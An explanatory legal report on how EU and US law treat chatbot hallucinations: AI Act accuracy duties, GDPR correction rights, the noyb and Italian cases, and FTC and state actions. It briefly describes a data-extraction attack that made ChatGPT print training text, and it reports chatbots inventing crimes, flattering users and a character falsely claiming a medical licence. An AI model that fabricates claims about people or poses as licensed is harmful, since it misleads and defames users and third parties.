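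The accuracy standard is much further behind. In February 2026, it was half of a draft on "Accuracy and robustness", which the committee was about to send to the Commission before opening an enquiry. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards office, listed that part of the series as "Transparency" and included no general accuracy standard among the major drafts. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, lists a new, separate Part 4 on accuracy that starts on 4 August 2026. The committee presumably kept its earlier text, but the new part still has to pass an enquiry.

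The quality management standard took most of a year to go from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, the accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry around the end of 2026 to be published before the duties begin, and the Commission would still have to review it. Many providers will probably have to meet Article 15 without the standard. The Commission could instead adopt *common specifications*, its own rules that create the same presumption of conformity.

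Even a finished standard may not set a minimum accuracy level. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will provide terms, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set an error rate for hiring software, for example.

A second draft standard, ISO/IEC 23282, covers how to measure the performance of language systems. DIN (2026) opened it to public comment in Germany from 4 September to 4 November. Its published table of contents lists dozens of tasks, including question answering and summarisation, but no heading mentions hallucination. Several of the draft's metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words that a system's answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference answer is "Dr Oldewick kept her licence in 2019", these metrics would give a high score to the false answer "Dr Oldewick lost her licence in 2019",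 because only one word differs.

### Can anyone enforce "appropriate"?

There are good reasons not to set a required level of accuracy in the Act. Article 15 covers exam marking, credit scoring, border control and surgical robots, and no single percentage could suit them all. Any figure would also soon be out of date, because error rates are falling quickly. Some errors also do more harm than others. Wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant may deprive that person of a job, which is worse than wasting an hour interviewing an unsuitable one. EU product law has worked this way for decades, with general requirements in legislation and technical detail in standards.

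Because the standard is missing, the provider chooses the metric, the test data and the threshold, and then assesses its own system. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a job. The provider of a tool that rejects everyone can truthfully claim 95% accuracy. A tool that accepts 40 of the 50 suitable applicants but also 60 unsuitable ones is only 93% accurate, yet most employers would probably prefer it.

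An authority could enforce Article 15 against a provider that had done no testing, had declared a figure that it could not reproduce, or had let its system deteriorate. It could probably also reject the 95% claim above, because the provider has to justify its choice of metric. Enforcement would be harder against a provider that honestly declares a mediocre result, such as 91%, on a sensible metric. To fine that provider, the authority would have to show that 91% was inappropriate when no official document gives a higher figure.

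Leaving the accuracy metric open is harder to defend than leaving the required level open. A standard could specify which errors the provider of a hiring tool must report without setting a maximum number. Buyers could then compare products, and authorities would gradually learn what good providers achieve. Article 15(2) already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

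Other critics think the Act is too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. The two complaints are compatible. A vague duty can be expensive to meet because a careful company does not know when it has done enough. The same vagueness can make the duty easy to evade, since any company can claim that it has complied.

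### What a general-purpose model owes instead

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has duties even when the chatbot built on it is not high-risk. The provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A provider that knows its model often invents legal citations should therefore tell a firm that is building a legal assistant. But the model does not have to reach any particular level of accuracy.

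Further duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most powerful ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, test it with hostile prompts, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The preamble mentions the spread of false content among such risks, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is large enough to affect something like public health or society as a whole. The sentence about Dr Oldewick would not qualify, though a model that gave millions of voters the wrong election date might.

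Most leading developers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a form with fields for a model's size, training data and energy use, but not for its error rate. An appendix to the safety and security chapter lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model behaviours that can give rise to systemic risk, and providers have to consider that list when they identify risks. The Code sets no test or limit for hallucination, which is not among the four risks that all these providers must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation.

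A company that follows the Code does not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

### False answers on very large platforms

The DSA's strictest duties can also cover AI systems that are not high-risk. They apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large", such as Google Search, Bing, Facebook and X. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for a yearly independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

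False information matters under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act only when it contributes to one of the risks listed there, which include harm to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The wrong opening year for a bridge in a search engine's AI summary would not count, but the wrong polling day or twice the safe dose of a heart drug could, especially if many people see it.

In March 2024, the Commission asked Bing, Google Search and six social media and video platforms about the risks of generative AI, including false answers ("hallucinations") that could mislead voters. It was not satisfied with Microsoft's reply about Bing, and in May 2024 it ordered the company to hand over internal documents and data within ten days or face a fine. By the end of 2025, neither step had led to a published finding of a breach. The formal investigation that the Commission opened into X's chatbot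 Grok in January 2026 was mainly about sexualised images.

The European Commission's election guidelines of March 2024 cover accuracy in more detail than the AI Act does. They recommend that very large services base AI answers about elections on reliable sources, ensure that citations match the cited content, warn users about errors and set metrics for factual accuracy. The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them should expect to have to show that its own measures are equally effective.

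Standalone chatbots may also come under the DSA's rules for very large platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025. That is far above the threshold, but the duties begin only after the Commission designates a service. Under the Digital Omnibus, regulators are to start with the DSA risk assessment and audit when an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, or qualifies as one itself. The AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act.

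### One model as a chatbot and as a hiring tool

Suppose a company offers a chatbot based on its own model. A smaller firm licenses the same model and uses it to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, which it sells to hospitals. Both products wrongly state that Dr Oldewick lost her licence in 2019. The chatbot gives this false information to a patient, while the hiring tool includes it in a summary for a hospital where she has applied for a job and ranks her last.

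| | General chatbot | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk? | No | Yes, under Annex III |
| Level of accuracy | None set | "Appropriate", throughout the tool's life |
| Accuracy figure | None required | Level and metrics in the instructions for use |
| Check before launch | None for accuracy | Provider's own conformity assessment |
| Duties after launch | Systemic risks only, if the model is powerful enough | Monitor performance, correct faults, report serious incidents |
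| Information for people | Users must know that they are dealing with AI | Hospital must tell applicants that it uses the tool |
| Supervisor | AI Office | National authority |
| DSA risk assessment | Only if the Commission designates the service | No |
| Start of the main duties | Already in force | 2 December 2027 |

The model company must provide the Article 53 documentation in both cases. The smaller firm must also have a written agreement with the model company about the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. Under the Omnibus, authorities can fine either company for neglecting this.

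Article 15 helps Dr Oldewick less than the table might suggest, because a single error is weak evidence of a breach. She can complain to the supervisor and ask the hospital to explain the tool's role in its decision, but the Act does not entitle her to compensation or a corrected summary.

The hospital could also paste the applications into the ordinary chatbot instead of using the specialised tool. Using a general system for recruitment would probably change its intended purpose and make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The hospital would then have to test the chatbot's accuracy, write the documentation and sign the declaration of conformity itself. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help with documents, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. A chatbot company can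 easily add that restriction to its terms of use, and the hospital would then have to prove the accuracy of a model that it cannot inspect.

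## Correcting false statements about people under EU data protection law

Unlike the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives Dr Oldewick a right to have the false sentence about her corrected. False information about a person counts as personal data just as true information does, and the GDPR applies to both general chatbots and hiring tools. The right is difficult to apply to a language model because the model contains no file on Dr Oldewick that anyone could correct.

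### What the accuracy principle requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR combines two duties. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", which looks like a duty of result. The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, which is a duty of conduct. A provider will naturally emphasise the second duty, because it can argue that some steps cost too much or don't work yet. But Article 5(2) requires the controller to demonstrate that it complies, so the person the data describes does not have to find out which steps the provider skipped.

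Whether data are accurate depends on why the controller uses them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice gave the example of a candidate's wrong answers in an exam, which are accurate personal data because the script is meant to show what the candidate knew. A provider could similarly argue that a chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, and that the sentence about Dr Oldewick is accurate because it serves that purpose.

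In May 2024 a task force of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, rejected this kind of defence for ChatGPT. It accepted that the purpose of training a model is not necessarily to provide accurate information. But it said that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as fact, so the answers must comply with the accuracy principle.

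OpenAI had also warned users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The task force thought such warnings helped to prevent misunderstandings but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). This seems right, because a warning under every answer doesn't identify for a patient which sentence is false. The Decoder reported that the task force also did not accept technical impossibility as an excuse. However, the task force's report contains only "preliminary views", as William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* points out, and it does not specify which measures would be enough.

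The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguishes the accuracy principle from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system's output is correct. A system can comply with the principle without being correct every time if the controller records its output as a guess rather than a fact. This approach suits a credit score, which is a prediction, but not an unqualified statement that a doctor lost her licence in 2019.

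### One request, step by step

Dr Oldewick starts by writing to the provider, by email or through its privacy form. She should include her question, the chatbot's answer, the date and proof that she still has her licence. She can ask for a copy of her data and any available information about its source (Article 15), for correction (Article 16) and for erasure (Article 17). Because she disputes the sentence, she can also demand that the provider restrict its use of the data while it checks the data's accuracy (Article 18). The request is normally free. The provider has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex.

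The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes the case of a person who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for all their personal data in its training text. OpenAI eventually explained that it had no index of people. It could search for a verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would miss other passages about the same person. It searched for the complainant's email address, found nothing and promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training. The complainant had already objected that OpenAI did not make the data easily accessible, but did not answer the regulator's last letter. The regulator closed the case as amicably resolved in May 2025, almost two years after the request.

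Correcting a chatbot's false statement is even harder. A clerk at a medical register could fix the mistake in a minute by changing "revoked" to "valid", and everyone who looked up the entry afterwards would see the right answer. A chatbot provider has several options, but all of them are less direct.

It can *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here correct statements about Dr Oldewick. OpenAI told the Italian authority in November 2023 that it corrected errors in this way where possible. But fine-tuning only changes how likely each answer is, so the model may learn to answer "Who is Dr Oldewick?" correctly and still include her when asked for a list of doctors who falsified records.

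A developer can also edit the model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found the internal numbers that a model relied on for a single fact and changed them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Later tests of such methods found that edited models often contradicted the new fact when they answered related questions. Editing also works best when the model consistently gives the same false answer, whereas a scandal it invents may differ each time.

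Retraining the whole model is the most drastic option. *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the campaign group noyb, argues that nobody can be sure a false output is gone unless the model is retrained. Even retraining may not be enough, because the model invented the sentence about Dr Oldewick, so there is no false web page to remove from its training text. Deleting every mention of her might make the model less likely to guess, but OpenAI has admitted that it cannot find every mention of a person.

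If none of this works, the provider can *filter* the output with separate software that blocks an answer before the user sees it. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. They included Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely linked to sexual harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted criminal. A name filter reliably blocks the false statement, but it also blocks every true statement about the person and about anyone else with the same name. This is a poor remedy for a cardiologist who wants patients to find her. A narrower filter could block only statements that she lost her licence, but it would have to recognise every way of wording them.

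Finally, the provider can let the chatbot search the web before it answers. This probably works best for someone like Dr Oldewick, whose hospital and medical register have accurate pages about her. It will help less if there is little about the person online, or if another company uses the same model without search.

GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* explains that, according to the task force, OpenAI steers people from correction towards erasure when correction is not feasible. Erasure is not equivalent to correction, because it leaves Dr Oldewick with no statement about her licence when she asked for a true one.

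She will also find it hard to check the result. A single correct answer proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. A model that still repeats the falsehood in 1% of its answers has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 questions without a mistake:

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A careful provider should therefore ask the question several hundred times before and after the fix, in different wordings and with web search both on and off, and keep the results. These results would be good evidence that it had taken "every reasonable step". If the provider refuses to act or the falsehood returns, Dr Oldewick can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. She might also have a claim for defamation.

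### Does a model store personal data?

Regulators and campaigners disagree about whether a language model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that it does not, because a model consists of numbers that represent how fragments of text relate to each other, and none of those numbers is a record about a person. On this view, personal data appear only when the model answers, so Dr Oldewick can demand correct answers but not changes to the model, and a reliable filter would be enough to meet that demand.

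noyb takes the opposite view. It argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a system as much as to data that the company shares, so a company may not hide a falsehood from users while keeping it in the model.

Models contain some personal data in a practical sense. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually printed passages of its training text, some with real people's contact details. A Munich court used similar reasoning in a copyright case in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics because simple prompts could retrieve them. The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, which said that authorities should decide case by case, depending on how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of the model.

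That test works better for memorised text than for hallucinations. If a chatbot accuses Dr Oldewick of fraud in one answer out of a hundred and of drunkenness in another, it would be odd to claim the model stores both accusations. A wrong birth date that appears every time is much closer to a stored record, even if nobody can find the model parameters responsible for it.

Whether or not the model itself contains personal data, the provider processes such data when the chatbot writes a sentence about a person, and the accuracy principle applies from then on. The dispute over what the model contains mainly affects the remedy. If the model contains the false data, an authority could order the provider to change or delete it, and a hospital that had downloaded a copy might have to do the same.

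### The two noyb complaints

noyb, which is based in Vienna, has asked regulators to enforce the accuracy principle against OpenAI in two cases. Neither had led to a decision by the autumn of 2026.

The first complaint began when ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. He asked OpenAI to give him his data and remove the false date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, or block it without blocking everything else about him. OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it had on him or where the data came from. In April 2024 noyb asked the Austrian authority to investigate, to order OpenAI to answer the access request and comply with the GDPR, and to impose a fine.

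The Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In September 2024 it decided that the case was not its responsibility alone, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission, according to the case log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. Noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, shows that the case was still pending two years and five months after noyb filed the complaint.

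The move to Ireland follows from the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, under which a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main EU office. OpenAI's lead authority has been the Irish regulator since 15 February 2024.

noyb tried to avoid Ireland in its second complaint, which it filed in Norway in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who is not a public figure, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to murder the third and was serving 21 years in prison. The story included his real home town and the correct number of sons, which would make it more believable to anyone who knew him. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply.

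In the complaint, noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine. noyb named OpenAI's American company in the complaint and argued that the Dublin office mainly handles sales and has no real control over the model. The case nevertheless moved from Norway to Ireland, whose regulator was the lead authority by June 2025. Twenty months after filing, noyb still listed the case as pending, with no new entry since that June.

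noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped producing the false murder story about Holmen after OpenAI added web search. OpenAI could argue that this was a reasonable step and that Holmen needs nothing more. noyb replies that the false data may still be in the system. This argument is weak if the model made up the story on the spot, but stronger if the model would produce it again with search switched off. The Irish regulator could test this by asking the model about Holmen a few hundred times without search.

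### The Italian fine and its annulment

On 30 March 2023, before OpenAI had an Irish office, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) temporarily prohibited it from processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The Garante's concerns included false information about people, poor privacy information, the lack of a legal basis for training and the lack of any age check.

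On 11 April the Garante offered to lift the restriction if OpenAI met nine conditions, which *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2024) sets out. The third required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who did not use ChatGPT, an online tool for correcting false information about them in ChatGPT's answers. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to delete their data instead.

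OpenAI reported back on 28 April, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The company had published a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and had given people forms for objecting to training and requesting deletion. New users had to enter their date of birth, and those under 13 could not open an account. However, OpenAI said that it was still researching how to correct false statements about people, who could meanwhile send their requests by email or through the deletion form. In November it said that it made corrections by fine-tuning where possible, and otherwise kept the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

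The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Accuracy was not among the reasons for the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists five breaches:

- OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante.
- It could not prove that it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data.
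- Its privacy policy was inadequate.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not carried out the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, whether the fine was too high or how accurate a chatbot has to be.

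The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which an authority must pass a case to another EU country if the company sets up its main EU office there during the investigation. The Irish regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority nine months before the fine. The Garante replied that this rule applied only to continuing breaches, which it had sent to Ireland, and that it could still punish breaches that had ended. The court disagreed. The opinion states that the question arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, which implies that it can arise with others. The judge also thought it illogical to make an authority's power depend on how long a breach lasted, because someone would have to investigate the breach to find out who was allowed to investigate it.

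The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga object in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the judgment may leave nobody able to punish what OpenAI did at launch. The Irish regulator's power comes from OpenAI's Irish office, which did not exist at the time. A company could therefore launch without an office and escape a fine by opening one when an authority is about to act. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle this. Their objection seems strong for a violation that ended before the office opened, such as the failure to report the data breach within 72 hours.

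This is less of a problem for accuracy. If a chatbot's false statements about people in 2026 breach the accuracy rule, the breach takes place in 2026, and the Irish regulator can clearly deal with it. Christakis and Monga write that the Garante referred one continuing breach to Ireland. That breach may well concern accuracy, which was one of the original concerns but is missing from the list of fined breaches.

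The 2023 restriction probably achieved more than the fine, since OpenAI changed its product within a month. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian fine as the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch period, although authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also opened investigations. The Polish investigation began with another complaint about invented biographical details. Providers therefore still have no ruling on whether a filter counts as a correction.

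### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would not change the accuracy principle or the right to correction. The bill is separate from the one that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. It was still a proposal in February 2026, when the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor published a joint opinion on it.

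Two of the bill's other changes could affect people in Dr Oldewick's position. It would confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, but people could object without giving a reason. Companies could also refuse an access request from someone who abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might try to refuse Dr Oldewick's request on this ground if it suspected she was collecting evidence for a lawsuit. She could answer that she needs to see the data to have the falsehood corrected.

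## Backing up accuracy claims under US consumer law

No general US statute requires a chatbot's answers to be true. The main public duty concerns what a company says about its product. If a provider advertises "99% accuracy on medical professionals", the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can demand evidence for that figure. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce similar laws.

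### What counts as a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled, and it presumes that express claims are material.

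If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC takes the audience into account, so it judges an advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC reasons that a factual claim implies that the company has grounds for it, so a claim made without grounds misleads customers. A provider that advertises 99% accuracy in March and runs its first test in April has therefore broken the law, even if the result is 99%.

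Advertisers don't need evidence for obvious exaggeration, or *puffery*, because ordinary customers do not take it seriously. "The friendliest chatbot on Earth" would probably count as puffery. But the FTC refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" in an advertisement for a television antenna, because it lent weight to the seller's other inflated claims.

### Workado's 98% detector

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online, and Workado had not trained it further. The students had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, but Workado told customers that the training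 text included blog posts and Wikipedia.

The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other plain writing, but Workado never tested the tool on such text. The students had published their own test results for non-academic text. The model's best accuracy there was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of AI-written texts.

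The first of these figures is the share of all texts that the model sorted correctly, while the second covers only the texts written by AI. If both came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have been right about nearly 96% of the human ones:

*(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%*

The FTC said the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss". That comparison is fair for a customer who wants to catch AI text, but a coin toss would also mislabel half of all human writers' work as AI-generated. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called the 53% an "accuracy rate". An agency punishing a company for a misleading percentage should distinguish the share of AI text a tool catches from its overall accuracy.

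The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025, lasts 20 years. Workado may not say that its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" whenever it makes the claim. The order also required Workado to email its subscribers about the case, keep detailed test records and send the FTC compliance reports. It includes no fine or refunds. Two campaign groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but the FTC replied that the duty to have evidence was enough.

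The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes an earlier version of the order, which included a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. This would have made the evidence easier for customers to see. The final order omits the duty, although its first clause still refers to it.

### A robot lawyer that nobody tested

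A claim needs evidence even if it contains no number. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and said it would write "ironclad" demand letters and help customers sue. The FTC treated the slogan as a factual claim that the service worked like a human lawyer (*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*).

DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Its employees had not checked the quality of most of the legal documents and advice, and it had not hired any lawyers to do so. If a customer wanted to sue someone for assault, the chatbot asked for a "short phrase" about the incident and then produced a half-page letter. The company's website also carried a quotation that compared the chatbot favourably with human lawyers. The site credited it to the Los Angeles Times, but a high-school student had written it for the newspaper's youth site.

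The FTC announced that its final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify everyone who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without sufficient evidence. In letters to people who had commented on the case, the FTC (2025) declined to require audits or a warning that the legal advice might be inaccurate. The order is meant to stop DoNotPay from overstating what its service can do, and it does not set a quality standard for DoNotPay's letters.

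### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Texas brought a similar case against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to Healthcare Dive, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals were using its products.

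The state's investigation found these figures "likely inaccurate", according to an announcement by the Texas Attorney General (2024), which did not give a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its numbers. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picked summaries at random, had a second AI compare them with the medical records, and sent any suspected severe hallucinations to a doctor for review.

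The weak point in this method is the second AI, because if the doctor sees only the summaries it flags, an error that both systems miss is not counted. Even with a perfect checker, Pieces would have needed to examine hundreds of thousands of summaries to prove a rate this low. The company reasonably said that the industry had no standard way of classifying such errors.

Pieces paid no fine, but it accepted more duties towards its customers than Workado did. For five years, whenever Pieces advertises a figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known limitations, risks to patients and misuses that make errors more likely, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces can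 ask to end the agreement after one year. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*, a breach of the agreement is by itself *prima facie* evidence of a violation, so Pieces would have to produce evidence to the contrary.

### What state attorneys general want now

Since late 2025, state attorneys general have asked companies to change their chatbots as well as their advertising. On 9 December 2025, a group of Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Sycophantic answers flatter users or agree with them too readily. The letter defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, which would include the wrong opening year for a bridge. The group had 42 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys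 General in Letter* (2025).

They made 16 demands and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several bear on accuracy. The companies should:

- test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional output before release, and publish the results
- keep a warning about harmful output permanently on the screen where users type
- let independent auditors examine the models
- log incidents publicly and notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful output
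- recall a product if they cannot stop dangerous output.

The letter creates no new law, so a company does not break the law merely by refusing its demands. The attorneys general argue that companies may already be violating state laws on deception, defective products and failure to warn. This argument is untested for ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong date, and the letter offers little support for applying it to them. Its examples are mostly suicides, violence, psychosis and sexual conversations with children, and most of its demands concern harmful output.

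Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose users create and talk to chatbot characters, mainly over harm to minors. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls the case the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026.

A Pennsylvania case has more to do with false output. In May 2026 the state and its medical board sued Character Technologies over a character called "Emilie". According to Dechert, the complaint alleges that Emilie offered psychiatric assessments, claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character more than 45,000 times by mid-April. TechTarget (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's longstanding Medical Practice Act rather than on the new AI laws that many states are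 passing.

Licensing laws can also apply to legal advice. In June 2023, the State Bar of California sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice alleging that its service amounted to practising law without a licence. These laws are poorly suited to preventing hallucination because they depend on who gives the advice, not on whether it is correct. A chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist could break them even if its diagnosis was correct, while one that gave the wrong dose of a heart drug might not if it didn't pose as a doctor.

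### Preparing a claim that holds up

The FTC's orders bind only the companies named in them. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in May 2025 that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims was still developing. But the Workado order lists the records that the FTC expects to see, so it is a useful guide for other companies. A provider that wants to advertise "99% accuracy on medical professionals" could proceed as follows.

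1. **Define the claim.** The provider must decide what it is counting. Suppose that each answer contains ten statements, that 99% of statements are true and that errors occur independently. Only about 90% of answers will then be free of errors, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A patient could reasonably take the slogan to be about whole answers, so the advertisement should specify "99% of individual statements". The provider must also decide how to count "I don't know".

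2. **Test the advertised use.** The questions should resemble those that patients ask, and should cover ordinary local doctors as well as famous ones. The provider should test the version that customers get, with the same search settings, and keep the test questions out of the training data. Workado relied on a test of a different kind of text, and DoNotPay ran no test of its main claim. After changing the model, the provider should test it again before repeating the figure.

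3. **Keep the record.** Workado must keep its test data, its reasons for choosing its metrics and its explanation of why the data suit the expected use. It must also keep preliminary analyses, and any tests or complaints that cast doubt on a claim. A company that follows this list cannot run five tests, advertise the best one and delete the rest. In Workado's case, the damaging results were already on the internet.

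4. **Disclose the limits.** If accuracy falls to 93% for doctors with little information online, the provider should say so next to the 99%. The FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because many people read only the headline. The Pieces settlement is a good model for what to disclose.

### Does the law reward silence?

A company could avoid most of this work by not mentioning accuracy. The order would have allowed Workado to drop its 98% claim and keep selling the same detector. In the email that the FTC drafted for Workado's customers, the company even says it hopes they will use the tool "as a guide" to improve their writing. A more honest competitor that tests its product and publishes an accuracy figure of 91%, however, gives regulators a claim to challenge.

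US consumer law is usually read as covering implied claims as well as explicit ones. According to the FTC's 1983 letter, offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose, so a company that sells a detector that doesn't work deceives its customers even if it publishes no accuracy figures. A product's name and design can also imply claims. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, warns companies about chatbot names, avatars and biographies that suggest professional credentials, and about disclaimers that the bot's behaviour contradicts. For example, the name "Dr Heart" implies a good deal about a product's accuracy, even if the provider adds "not medical advice" in grey type.

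This reply works well for specialised products, but less well for general chatbots. A medical summary has a clear purpose, so readers can easily tell when it fails. A general chatbot has many uses, and one that answers seven questions out of eight correctly is arguably fit for many of them. The FTC also accepts that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would help customers. If the provider of a plainly named chatbot promised nothing about accuracy, the FTC would probably struggle to build a deception case on the false sentence about Dr Oldewick.

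Section 5 also prohibits *unfair* practices, and the FTC has used that power before to make sellers disclose information. In 1979 it adopted a rule for home insulation that set a standard test and required sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. Buyers could not compare products or protect themselves without a common measure, and people choosing a chatbot have much the same problem. One group that commented on the Workado case asked the FTC to call the company's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, but the FTC declined. A disclosure rule would also be harder to write for chatbots than for insulation, which has one main purpose, because people use chatbots for thousands of different tasks.

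## Meeting the US government's demand for truthful AI

US consumer law does not require AI providers to promise accuracy, but federal agencies can refuse to buy from providers that don't. Since December 2025, agencies have had to include terms on truthfulness in nearly every new contract for a language model. The Trump administration also argues that some state laws make AI less truthful, and it has asked the FTC to explain when federal law overrides them.

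### Two conditions for selling to the government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, so this one affects AI companies only through their contracts with those agencies.

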